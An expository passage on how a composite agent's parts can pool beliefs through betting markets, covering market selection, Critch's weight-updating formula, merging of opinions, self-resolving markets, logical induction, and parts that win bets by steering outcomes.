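With a finite number of traders, an inaccurate one has no chance of being lucky forever, but with enough traders, one can be. Suppose 1,024 people each predict a different sequence of ten coin tosses with complete certainty. One of them must be right, although none of them knows anything about the coin.

Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, studies a continuum of traders, one for every possible fixed belief. An urn starts with one red and one white ball. After each draw, someone returns the ball with another of the same colour. One group sees the contents of the urn before every draw, so its members always know the true chances. Traders in the other group see nothing and never change their beliefs, so each of them is wrong.

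The draws have the same distribution as if a fixed chance of red had been picked at the start, with every value equally likely. Some uninformed trader therefore happens to hold a belief that almost exactly matches the long-run frequency of red, while the informed traders have to adjust their beliefs as the urn's proportion of red settles.

Which group wins depends on the traders' attitudes to risk. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), neither group gains on the other. If η is below 1, the uninformed traders save more, because each expects to do very well in the futures she considers likely, and the informed group's consumption shrinks toward zero relative to theirs. At η = ½, this ratio roughly halves whenever the number of draws quadruples. If η is above 1, the informed group has the advantage.

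Prices still become accurate. After seven red draws and three white, the urn holds eight red balls and four white, so the chance of red is 8/12. With logarithmic utility, the wealth-weighted average belief of the uninformed traders is also 8/12, because the group learns like a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over the chance of red. An agent could likewise forecast well after losing all its informed parts. With finitely many parts, though, it could do so only approximately and for a limited time.

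Conversely, traders can lose their whole share of the wealth and still affect prices. Massari cites models in which this happens when people consume nothing until the end and the losing traders were overconfident about extremely unlikely events.

### One price, several priors

The whole agent still has a sharp credence about a coin if its parts freely trade tickets on it. Ana and Ruth may hold credences of 60 and 40 per cent forever, but a heads ticket has only one price at any moment, perhaps 43p today and 58p after a run of heads. If the agent buys below that price and sells above it, its credence is sharp, though unstable. It would always accept at least one of the two bets in Elga's example, whereas a committee with vetoes might reject both.

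Trading costs can make someone with a precise credence bet like someone with an imprecise one. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a coin lands heads. Someone who is 50 per cent sure of heads and pays a 3p fee per trade will buy below 47p, sell above 53p and do nothing in between. Someone who pays no fee and has a credence ranging from 47 to 53 per cent will do the same, so we can't tell from their bets alone which of them is imprecise. One way to tell them apart is to remove the fee and see whether the gap between buying and selling prices closes.

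A claim with no market has no price, so betting cannot give the agent a sharp credence in it. If the sisters cannot trade on showers against storms, their betting gives the farm no credence about which is likelier, however long they have traded tickets on everything else.

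## Disagreements that no bet can settle

Ana and Ruth could at least start selling tickets on showers against storms, since anyone can see which kind of rain has fallen. Some claims could never have a working market, because nobody will learn whether they are true, or the answer will come too late to be useful. Premise 1 of the argument for one prior covers only observable matters, but a composite agent often has to act on other matters too.

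### Why the weights stay where they are

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* gives a formula in which each observation multiplies the ratio of the sisters' weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If those probabilities always match, the weights never change, however much the sisters disagree about what causes the observations.

Suppose deep ploughing injures earthworms, which both sisters would mind if earthworms can feel pain. Ana is 80 per cent sure that they can, and Ruth is 30 per cent sure. They agree about how worms behave and what any experiment on them would find. Ploughing is worth 100 if worms cannot feel pain and 0 if they can, while leaving the field alone is worth 50 either way.

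Ploughing is worth 20 by Ana's credences and 70 by Ruth's. With equal weights, the farm is 55 per cent sure that worms feel pain, so ploughing is worth 45 and the farm leaves the field alone. If Ana's weight were below 40 per cent, the farm would plough. A century of observations would not change this. A poor starting weight can therefore decide what happens to the field every year, whereas in a market on coin tosses it reduces accuracy by only a limited amount, however long the series runs.

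The weights can still change for reasons unrelated to worms. Suppose Ana is 80 per cent sure of a dry week and Ruth 30 per cent sure, and both think the weather has nothing to do with worms. If the sisters start with equal weights, a dry week raises Ana's weight to 73 per cent and the farm's credence in worm pain to 66 per cent. A wet week lowers her weight to 22 per cent and the farm's credence to 41 per cent, so the farm ploughs. Critch's formula makes the weather affect how the farm treats worms because each weight applies to a sister's whole prior.

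### Where bets fail

The two hypotheses about the worms have the same observable consequences. (Mathematical sentences that no proof can settle raise a related problem, discussed in the next section.) In other cases the outcome is observable but arrives too late. Suppose the sisters must decide this autumn whether to let a company bury waste under a field, and they disagree about whether the containers will leak within 200 years. Somebody may eventually find out, but the decision is irreversible and the farm will probably be gone by then. Even if the farm lasted, the winner of a bet could use her extra influence only on later decisions.

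Winnings can also be worthless if the outcome someone bets on happens. In Critch's example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80 per cent sure that they won't. Critch suggests that Alice ask their machine to favour her values if the Horsemen come, in exchange for favouring Bob's if they don't. If the machine started by giving both sets of values equal weight, the weight on Alice's would rise to 82 per cent if the Horsemen came and fall to 11 per cent if they didn't.

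This is a good bet for Alice only if the machine can still do something for her after the Horsemen arrive. If they end everything at once, she would give up influence in the only future where it exists and get nothing in return. Critch's theorem doesn't require her to accept, since it leaves the starting weights open. A starting weight of 8/9 for Alice would become exactly 1/2 after a quiet night.

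A bet also cannot settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The farm has pulled down its old barn. Ana is 80 per cent sure that the barn would have stood another winter, and Ruth is 30 per cent sure. Critch's formula uses only the probabilities of readings given the actions that the machine took, so the sisters' opinions about the barn do not affect their weights. A ticket that depended on keeping the barn would be void, a problem that a later section discusses.

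A harder version of this involves evidential correlations, where one agent's choice is evidence about another's without influencing it, for instance because the two reason alike. Suppose the sisters must decide whether to save water, and so must a farmer across the valley who grew up with them. Neither side sees the other's choice first. The sisters' farm loses 25 if they save and gains 100 if he does. Ana thinks he is 60 per cent likely to save if they do and 20 per cent if they don't. Ruth thinks it is 20 per cent either way.

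With equal weights, saving is worth 0.4 × 100 − 25 = 15 and not saving is worth 20, so the farm doesn't save. Both sisters gave the other farmer a 20 per cent chance of saving if the farm didn't, so his choice doesn't change their weights, and the farm makes the same choice the following year. It could save once as an experiment, but the result would be hard to interpret. If the sisters decided by coin toss, for example, the other farmer's reasoning would no longer resemble theirs, and there would be no reason to expect his choice to match.

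Questions of value may have no observable consequences. Ana thinks a promise to their late mother obliges them to keep the orchard, while Ruth thinks promises to the dead do not bind anyone. In Critch's formula, this is a difference between their utility functions, and only their probabilities change the weights. Ana's view of promises can therefore gain influence if she forecasts rain well, even though nobody has learned whether it is correct.

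### What the merging theorem promises

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem may seem to guarantee that enough shared evidence will end such disagreements. It concerns the total variation distance between two people's beliefs, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines as the largest gap between their probabilities for any one event. The distance is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if one of them is certain of something that the other rules out.

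The theorem applies to each sister separately. If Ana rules out everything that Ruth rules out, Ana must be certain that the distance between their forecasts of the whole future will shrink to zero. Ruth must also be certain of this only if she rules out everything that Ana rules out.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this condition is essentially necessary. The sisters violate it when Ana is certain that a coin lands heads with chance 0.9 and Ruth is certain that the chance is 0.1. Both theories allow every finite series of tosses, but each sister rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects, so the distance between their forecasts stays at 1 forever. Betting can move all the influence to one sister, although their opinions never merge. With the worms, the sisters forecast everything observable identically from the start, and betting moves no influence.

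The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who initially gives a coin an 11 per cent chance of landing heads and an optimist who gives it 89 per cent, when the true chance is 65 per cent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but the distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. After n tosses that distance is roughly 5.85/√n, so reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

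Strictly, the theorem does not apply to this coin. It concerns only what each person is certain will happen, and both the sceptic and the optimist give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65 per cent. Their forecasts still merge, because with enough data both posteriors approach the same normal distribution. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) likewise observes that Blackwell and Dubins's result, on its Bayesian interpretation, is only about a Bayesian's own beliefs.

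Most important for the farm, the theorem covers only events that the evidence can eventually reveal. The sisters can satisfy its condition for everything they will ever observe and still keep their credences of 80 and 30 per cent about worms.

A hidden disagreement can even spread to new questions. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two people who agree that a coin is fair and independent of some fact G. One gives G a probability of 10 per cent and the other gives it 90. Both give 50 per cent to the claim that the coin and G "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. When they see the coin land heads, the first drops to 10 per cent on this claim and the second rises to 90. If G is hidden, no later evidence undoes this new disagreement.

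Nielsen and Stewart also prove a version of the merging theorem with a weaker condition. Under that condition, a Bayesian must be certain that she and the other person will either reach consensus or polarise, but she need not be certain which.

The evidence may be uncertain, as when the sisters glimpse a barometer through fog. *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger 2015) extends the merging theorem to one method of updating on such evidence. Nielsen and Stewart point out that the paper also identifies a class of cases in which the disagreement persists.

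### Paying for the end of the world in advance

Alice can bet Bob that the world will end if he pays her beforehand, since she cannot collect her winnings afterwards. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the world will end within a year, and he thinks the chance is 20 per cent. He gives her £100 today, and she promises to pay him £R in a year if the world still exists. On average, she expects to repay £0.1R and he expects to receive £0.8R, so both expect to gain if R is between 125 and 1,000. They could also trade influence instead of money, giving Alice a larger say this year and a smaller one afterwards.

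The deal needs no common prior, because the disagreement makes it attractive. But Alice must have something worthwhile to do with the money before the end, and she could spend any savings of her own first. Bob also has to trust her to repay money that she intends to spend. The deal is a loan at a high rate of interest, which an impatient borrower would also accept, so we can't tell from its terms how likely Alice thinks the end is.

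Bets on whether the world will end can move influence in only one direction, towards whoever thinks the end less likely. Suppose Alice puts the chance of the world ending at 10 per cent a year and Bob puts it at 1 per cent. Each year of survival multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.90/0.99. If they start with equal weights, hers falls to 13 per cent after 20 years. Bayes' rule requires this, because survival was more likely on Bob's view. But if Alice is right, there is an 88 per cent chance that the world will have ended by then, leaving nobody to give her the influence back. Under Premise 3, bets move influence towards the better predictor, but here they can do so only if that is Bob.

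### Proxies and judges

The sisters could bet on something observable that bears on the hidden fact, but then the fact would not be completely hidden. Suppose researchers plan to test whether a painkiller changes the behaviour of injured worms. The sisters agree that the chance of a change is 90 per cent if worms feel pain and 30 per cent if they don't. Ana then puts the overall chance of a change at 78 per cent and Ruth puts it at 48 per cent, so they can bet, and the result will be evidence about whether worms feel pain. In the original example, by contrast, the sisters agreed about what every experiment would find.

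Now suppose Ruth thinks that the drug only sedates worms, and puts the chance that it changes their behaviour at 78 per cent whether or not they feel pain. Both sisters then give the result the same probability, so they have nothing to bet on. If the drug does change the worms' behaviour, Ana's credence in pain rises to 92 per cent and Ruth's stays at 30. A proxy can settle whether worms feel pain only if the sisters agree on how the evidence bears on that question, though their priors about pain itself can differ.

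Another proxy is a track record on similar questions. Ana and Ruth each have a method for estimating how alike two people's decisions will be, and they could test both methods on neighbours whose choices they can observe. The sister with the better record would then get more say about the farmer across the valley. This is reasonable if skill at the tested questions carries over to the untested one, but no bet on the neighbours can show that it does.

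The sisters could also let a later or better-informed judge decide. Suppose a ticket on worm pain pays out according to the credence that an eminent biologist will announce in ten years, and both sisters are sure that the biologist will say either 90 or 10 per cent. If both trust her, they will adopt whichever figure she gives. Ana's current credence of 80 per cent then implies that she is 87.5 per cent sure of hearing 90, while Ruth's 30 per cent implies that she is 25 per cent sure, so they can bet on the announcement. If the biologist says 10, Ana's weight falls from 50 to 14 per cent, and both sisters then hold a credence of 10 per cent.

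The sisters can therefore use a judge without having the same prior about worms, but they must both believe that they should adopt the biologist's opinion. If Ruth thinks the biologist is just sentimental about animals, the announcement will settle the bet without changing Ruth's opinion of worms. The ticket's price would also be misleading, because Ruth would pay £80 for a £100 ticket on a claim she thinks is probably false if she expected the biologist to endorse it strongly enough.

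### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecaster as the judge. Participants give their forecasts in turn, and each sees all the earlier ones. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few participants receive a flat fee, and the final forecast r determines what everyone else earns. Someone who moved the forecast from q′ to q gets

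r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

She does best, on average, by reporting the final forecast she expects. If everyone has the same prior and reports honestly, the final forecaster will know everything she knows and more. A Bayesian expects a better-informed person who shares her prior to end up, on average, at her current credence. The final forecast she expects is therefore her own credence, so she does best by reporting it honestly.

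She might still gain by exaggerating, because the formula rewards confident agreement more than hesitant agreement, and her report could make the final forecaster more confident. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by ensuring that enough independent evidence arrives after her report to make its effect negligible. Suppose each later participant has a hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. By their formula, 45 later hints are enough to keep the final credence she expects within one percentage point of her own, whatever she reports. An agent with only a few parts could not supply that many hints.

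The proof also assumes that everyone has the same prior and knows that everyone does, that participants are rational and indifferent to risk, and that each has some private evidence, which is independent of the others' evidence given the true answer. Ana and Ruth have different priors and no private evidence about worms. Suppose everyone knows that the last forecaster will be honest. If she is Ruth, Ana should report Ruth's 30 per cent. If she is equally likely to have Ana's prior or Ruth's, everyone before her should report 55 per cent, whatever they believe. The forecasts then depend on who is likely to forecast last, and the farm again gets an average with fixed weights.

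Without a common prior, the market could also settle on any number that all the traders expect each other to repeat. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that repeating one forecast is an equilibrium even in their model, but consider it less plausible because it pays nothing, whereas honest reporting pays on average. They suggest that an organiser who has trusted people place them at the end of the market, which amounts to appointing judges.

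*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, and describes a market that pays out at its own final price as a bubble without a fundamental value. It also discounts the apparent success of a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75 per cent of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had thought they were in an ordinary market, so their accuracy is no evidence that people forecast well when they know that only the final price counts. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves list empirical tests as the most important work still to do.

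### Ploughing in the meantime

The sisters must decide whether to plough the field this year, even if they never find a way to bet. One option is to keep their weights fixed and act on a credence of 55 per cent that worms feel pain. No outsider can make money from a claim whose truth is never revealed, because bets on it never pay out. But two changes to the way the sisters farm could together guarantee a gain, as the two bets on the weather did, even if one change is good only if worms feel pain and the other only if they don't. If each sister had a veto, each might again block one change, whereas sisters who acted on a single credence would never refuse both.

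The objection to fixed weights is that the 55 per cent has no basis in evidence about worms. It is an average of two priors, with weights set by a bargain. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) criticises methods that combine only people's credences, because very different bodies of evidence can lead to the same group credence. The farm's 55 per cent would look the same if the sisters had studied worms for years.

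The farm could instead keep the whole range from 30 to 80 per cent, which describes the disagreement more accurately, but it would still need a rule for acting. If any change requires both sisters' consent, the farm will do whatever it did last year, regardless of the weights. If the farm judges each option by its lowest expected utility, ploughing scores 20 and leaving the field scores 50, so Ana gets her way however little influence she has.

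A range can also widen in response to irrelevant evidence. If the two people in Nielsen and Stewart's example formed a committee, its credence in the "match" would be exactly 50 per cent before the toss and would range from 10 to 90 per cent afterwards, whichever way the coin landed. This effect is called dilation, and Nielsen and Stewart note that some philosophers count it against imprecise credences. If the committee gave its two members equal fixed weights, its credence would stay at 50 per cent.

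Fixed weights therefore seem the better guide to action, provided that the farm does not mistake the resulting number for a discovery about worms.

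## Logical induction, a market of traders with precise prices

Ana and Ruth could also disagree about mathematics. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. No sensor reading is evidence about the digit, but either sister could find it by calculating. Until she does, a credence of 10 per cent seems sensible. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, expects most readers to give the same credence for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, although nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π.

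The laws of probability rule this credence out. The axioms of arithmetic determine whether the digit is a 7, just as they determine that 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be equally certain of the right answer to both. A bookie who has done the calculation can take money from anyone who isn't. The ideal Bayesians of the earlier sections therefore never need to calculate anything, and Critch's theorem doesn't cover people who change their minds by thinking.

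*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard for reasoners who need time to think. A reasoner may lose some money to a better mathematician who trades at its prices, but no efficient trading method should make unlimited profits from those prices at limited risk. The five researchers, including Critch, also constructed a market that meets the standard.

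### Traders that can see the prices

Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The price of sentence φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the reasoner's credence in φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process publishes theorems, and the finite list it has published by day n, called D_n, might contain, for example, every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

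A trader is a program that produces a new trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including today's, into buy and sell orders. An efficient trader must produce its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

One simple trader compares φ with "not not φ", buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other. It can profit when the two prices differ without having a credence in φ, whereas Ana and Ruth bet only because each has her own credence.

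A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. To see why, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, so a share is worth $1 below that price and nothing at or above it. A trader that bought one share at every price below 50 cents and sold one at every other price would trade at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must trade zero shares at some price in between.

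### When a trader exploits the market

Many mathematical claims stay unproved for a long time, some forever, so payouts alone cannot measure how well a trader is doing. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value the trader's holdings in possible worlds. A world W makes each sentence true or false and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. It is plausible on day n if it makes every theorem in D_n true. If T_i is the trade on day i, including the cash that changed hands, then W(T_1 + … + T_n) is the trader's net worth on day n if W is the true world.

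A trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on, each share it buys is worth $1 in every plausible world, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

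A trader can also profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but can't prove or refute either part. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so shares that cost $5 are worth at least $10. Betting can therefore force the prices of undecidable claims to be consistent with each other, even though it never reveals which are true.

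### How the construction finds its prices

In the simplest case, one trader trades shares in one sentence. At price p it orders 5 × (0.8 − p) shares, where a negative order is a sale. An adjustment rule adds the number of shares ordered to the price and keeps the result between $0 and $1. At 50 cents the trader orders 1.5 shares, so the adjusted price is capped at $1. At 80 cents it orders none, so the price stays the same. A price that this rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point.

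With many sentences, the possible prices form a cube with one dimension for each sentence. Because orders vary continuously with prices, the adjustment is a continuous map from the cube to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At a fixed point, the trader buys shares only at a price of $1 and sells them only at a price of $0, so neither trade can make a profit in any world.

The algorithm cannot always compute a fixed point exactly, so it searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the orders for day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days, the trader gains less than $1.

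These prices defeat a single trader. To defeat every efficient trader, the construction gives each one a budget and combines them into one. If a trader has 40 cents of its budget left in some plausible world, and today's order would lose 80 cents there, the construction halves the order. If the trader's original strategy has already lost the whole budget in some plausible world, the construction stops it from trading. A trader whose losses would never have reached its budget can trade as before.

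Nobody can tell in general whether a program is efficient, so the construction lists every pair of a program and a time limit. If a program exceeds its limit, it places no orders that day. On day n, the construction takes the first n traders on the list and makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds everything up. The result is one large trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. (The copies are infinite in number, but those with large enough budgets all behave alike, so the sum takes only finitely many steps.)

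The firm can lose at most $2, however badly the copies trade, because b × 2^(−k−b) adds up to 2 over all values of k and b. If trader 3 could exploit the market with a budget of $5, the firm would receive 1/256 of that copy's profits, minus at most $2 in losses from the other copies, so the firm's profits would also be unlimited. But the market sets its prices to keep the firm's gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

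### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion alone, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any market lacking the property. The sketches below leave out the adjustments that make each trader's orders continuous.

*Prices converge.* If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high. The trader would gain at least 20 cents a cycle and never risk more than 40. The price must therefore settle to a limit, P_∞(φ).

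*The limits are coherent.* Suppose the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, but the limiting prices are 30 cents for φ, 40 for ψ and 80 for "φ or ψ". A trader could buy one share each of φ and ψ, sell one share of "φ or ψ" and gain 10 cents a day, since the payoffs cancel out in every plausible world. In the limit, theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the prices of all the other sentences obey the laws of probability.

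*Prices can reflect a pattern before it is proved.* Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove that it always does. The nth claim says that it does so on input n. The claims are quick to write down, but proving each one means waiting for the program to finish. If the nth claim often cost less than 90 cents on day n, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents. The price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach $1, even if the proof is centuries away. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Similarly, the market comes to give each possible value of the nth digit of π a probability of about 10 per cent, provided that no efficient trader can predict the digits better.

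*The price of an undecidable sentence never settles at $0 or $1.* Suppose the price fell towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. Since some plausible world always makes the sentence true, the trader's possible winnings would grow without limit. The same argument, with the trader selling shares instead of buying them, shows that the price can't approach $1.

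One such sentence is the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which the axioms cannot prove if they are consistent. A logical inductor becomes confident that no proof of up to n symbols reaches a contradiction, and the same holds for any length that a program can compute from n. But its probability that no proof of any length does so stays below 1.

### One price for each claim, but many possible priors

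A logical inductor has a sharp credence in every sentence on every day because its definition requires one price for each sentence. The traders do not have to agree, and many have no credences that could agree. In the limit, the inductor has one prior over everything that the axioms leave open, but that prior depends on the list of traders.

Suppose a program that bets on Ana's behalf is first on the list and one that bets on Ruth's behalf is second. Counting all its copies, the first has a weight of 1/2 and the second has a weight of 1/4. They disagree about an undecidable sentence, to which Ana gives 80 per cent and Ruth 30. Each wants to hold a number of shares equal to the gap between her credence and the price. If nobody else trades, their holdings balance at

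(1/2 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.3) / (3/4),

or 63 cents. If Ruth's program came first, the price would be 47 cents. No theorem will ever take money from either of them, so both can keep their shares and the price never moves.

The order in which traders are listed can affect the final prices even when every efficient trader takes part. Suppose the axioms leave a symbol b unconstrained, and one inductor's price for b settles at 70 cents. Swapping b and "not b" in every trader's program produces a list of essentially the same traders in a different order. The inductor built from that list also satisfies the criterion, but its price for b settles at 30 cents.

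Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting probability of an undecidable sentence is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is the length of the shortest program that produces the sentence. This minimum is higher for simpler sentences, but C can be tiny and can differ between inductors. The criterion therefore leaves the choice of prior almost as open as the rule against Dutch books did. An inductor can't rule out an undecidable sentence, but it could give a low probability to one that both sisters consider likely.

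Averaging the prices of two logical inductors does not always produce another logical inductor. Sam Eisenstat asked whether it would, and *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives a counterexample. Let φ_n be the sentence "the first inductor's price for φ_n on day n is below 50 cents". The first inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents so closely that efficient traders cannot tell whether they are below it. The second inductor gives its traders enough time to compute the first one's prices, so its own price for φ_n is close to $1 if the sentence is true and close to $0 if it is false.

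The average of the two is then about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 for a false one. An efficient trader can tell from the average price whether the sentence is true and make about 25 cents a share. A fixed average exposed the farm to a sure loss when the coin landed heads, and here it turns two unexploitable markets into an exploitable one. The inductors eventually agree about each φ_n, so the problem is their prices before the proofs arrive.

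### Incoherent prices at finite times

The prices on a particular day may be incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market whose prices do not yet reflect how "and" works for two sentences, φ and ψ. On day 17 it prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents but ψ alone at only 1 cent. An outsider could sell the first, buy the second and keep at least 11 cents whatever happened. The criterion allows losses like this as long as no efficient trader can accumulate unlimited profits from them. The market would still be a logical inductor even if every price were set to zero on day 23.

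An agent that used these prices would therefore have a precise credence in every sentence, but its credences on any given day might not form a coherent prior. The argument for one prior requires that the parts' credences already satisfy the laws of probability, and a logical inductor's prices are guaranteed to do so only in the limit.

*Universal inductors* describes a variant that predicts an endless string of bits, starts with no theorems, and is a probability distribution at every finite stage. *What are universal inductors again* explains how this variant can reason about any chosen theory. Each bit stands for a sentence, and conditioning the distribution on the bits for proven theorems gives the probabilities of the other sentences. A single prior over strings can therefore provide credences about Peano arithmetic or set theory.

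There are still many such priors. For any coherent probabilities over a finite number of bits, some universal inductor has a limit arbitrarily close to them. *Universal inductors* leaves open whether any two of these limits must dominate each other, meaning that each gives every finite string at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. If they do, neither rules out anything the other allows, so Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem applies to them, but it doesn't cover bits that the evidence never reveals.

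### Comparison with a fixed group of Kelly bettors

Garrabrant and colleagues say their work extends the markets that Beygelzimer and colleagues studied, but the two kinds of market support different conclusions about the parts of an agent.

| | Fixed group of Kelly bettors | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A fixed list, each with coherent credences | A growing list that eventually includes every efficient trader |
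| Price | Average credence, weighted by wealth | A price at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing |
| Payouts | Every bet pays out before the next round | Some shares never pay out |
| Prices on a given day | Coherent | Possibly incoherent |
| Guarantee | Total log loss at most ln(1/w_i) above member i's | No efficient trader makes unlimited profits at limited risk |

In the Kelly market, if one member predicts best, she eventually owns almost everything. In a logical inductor, a trader can make money by correcting one kind of mistake, then have nothing left to gain once the market learns to avoid it. The trader that compares φ with "not not φ" may affect thousands of prices without assigning a probability to any of the sentences. No single trader has to end up with most of the influence, and the limiting prior does not have to be any one trader's prior.

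Logical induction lends some support to premise 3 of the argument for one prior, since traders that spot real patterns gain money and change the prices. It does not support premise 4. The market ends with one prior because no trader can profit from it any further, and the traders that shaped that prior may all still be in the market.

The choice of which traders to admit is also partly arbitrary, but it matters less than it might seem. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that an ordinary inductor's prices on certain days, spaced further and further apart, form an inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. A market of limited traders can therefore match a market of more powerful ones if it has much longer to run.

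### Slow prices and missing decisions

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It has to simulate more traders each day and then search through possible price lists until one works. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give its running time, which depends heavily on the order in which it lists traders and prices.

Even a faster version would come with no general way to work out how long to wait before trusting a price. Suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence and each level of confidence, a day by which the price must have reached that level if the sentence is a theorem. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price had missed one of these deadlines. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, and any other sentence would eventually miss a deadline because its price stays away from $1. This procedure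 would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

The inductor may also fail to approach certainty about a general law, such as the consistency of arithmetic, even as it confirms the law in one case after another. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable procedure can approach beliefs that meet a weak standard of coherence, leave undecidable claims open and also become certain of every law whose instances all hold. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) also studies the limits of computable inductive logics.

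Recent work still uses the basic idea. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to a problem with programs that cooperate only if they can prove that their partner will. Such a program either finds a proof within its time limit or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor can give a probability in between. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related fixed-point argument for predictors that must account for predictors like themselves. Its predictor consults an oracle, and the proof must show that there is an oracle whose answers match what a predictor using those answers would compute.

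Logical induction also has no settled account of action. An agent using the algorithm cannot direct its computation toward a particular question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, however urgently it needs the answer. Choosing between actions raises a deeper difficulty. If an agent is a fixed program, logic already determines which action it will take, and asking what would happen if it took another is like asking what would follow if a theorem were false.

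Mathematicians can answer some questions of this kind. In 1993, before Fermat's last theorem was proved, they could have described what its falsity would imply about elliptic curves. A logical inductor may also have reasonable conditional prices for a while, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee it, because the probability of the false claim goes to zero. An agent that relied on these prices could reject an action because of a bad estimate of its results, and so never find out that the estimate was wrong. The next section discusses bounded inductive rationality, a related theory designed for choices, and what happens when traders' bets can influence the outcomes.

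## Parts that win bets by steering what happens

Premise 3 of the argument for one prior is that bets move influence towards better predictors. This is plausible only if the bettors cannot affect the outcomes. The parts of an agent usually can, because they help choose its actions, and those actions affect what it later observes. A part can steer outcomes by making its own forecast come true, by choosing actions whose results only it can foresee, or by shifting a price so that its profitable bet is the one that counts.

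### Making a forecast come true

Suppose Ana and Ruth each have half the influence over the farm, and untended hay has a 50 per cent chance of a top grade. Ana secretly plans to turn the hay every day, which raises the chance to 90 per cent, so she bets at 90 per cent while Ruth bets at 50. If the hay gets a top grade, Ana's share of the influence rises to 64 per cent. Ana could instead leave the hay in the rain, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, and bet against a top grade. If the hay then misses a top grade, her share rises by the same amount. She gains as much influence by spoiling the crop as by tending it, and spoiling it is easier.

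Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, study a market of this kind, in which two traders can each take costly actions to influence the event they bet on. Other researchers have looked for payment rules that reward accurate forecasts without encouraging harmful actions, which *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) calls "principal-aligned" rules. Such rules suit a principal who prefers some outcomes to others, but an agent whose parts want different things may have no such preference of its own.

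Persuasion can also make a forecast come true. *Predicting Decisions and Their Effects* describes a trader who bets that a decision-maker will choose A, then immediately publishes an argument for A. The article presents this as a benefit because the market pays people to do research, but the trader profits from any argument that persuades the decision-maker, sound or not.

A part can sometimes steer what happens through its forecast alone. Suppose the neighbours help with the harvest only if they expect others to come, and they judge this from the price of a ticket in the farm's market. At 10p, enough of them come one time in ten. At 50p they come half the time, and at 90p nine times in ten. All three prices are accurate, so no record of past harvests can show that one is better than another. A part that wants to minimise its log loss expects to lose 0.69 at 50p and 0.33 at either 10p or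 90p. It therefore prefers either extreme to 50p but is indifferent between the two, although the farm badly needs the help.

Waldhausen and Griffin (2025), in *Binary Option Market Manipulation by Influencing Belief Dynamics*, model traders whose beliefs drift towards the price. Traders with much more purchasing power than others can create bubbles, and private communication between traders makes them worse. The price in this model changes only beliefs, but an agent that acted on such a price would be acting on its error.

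### Choosing what only the steerer can predict

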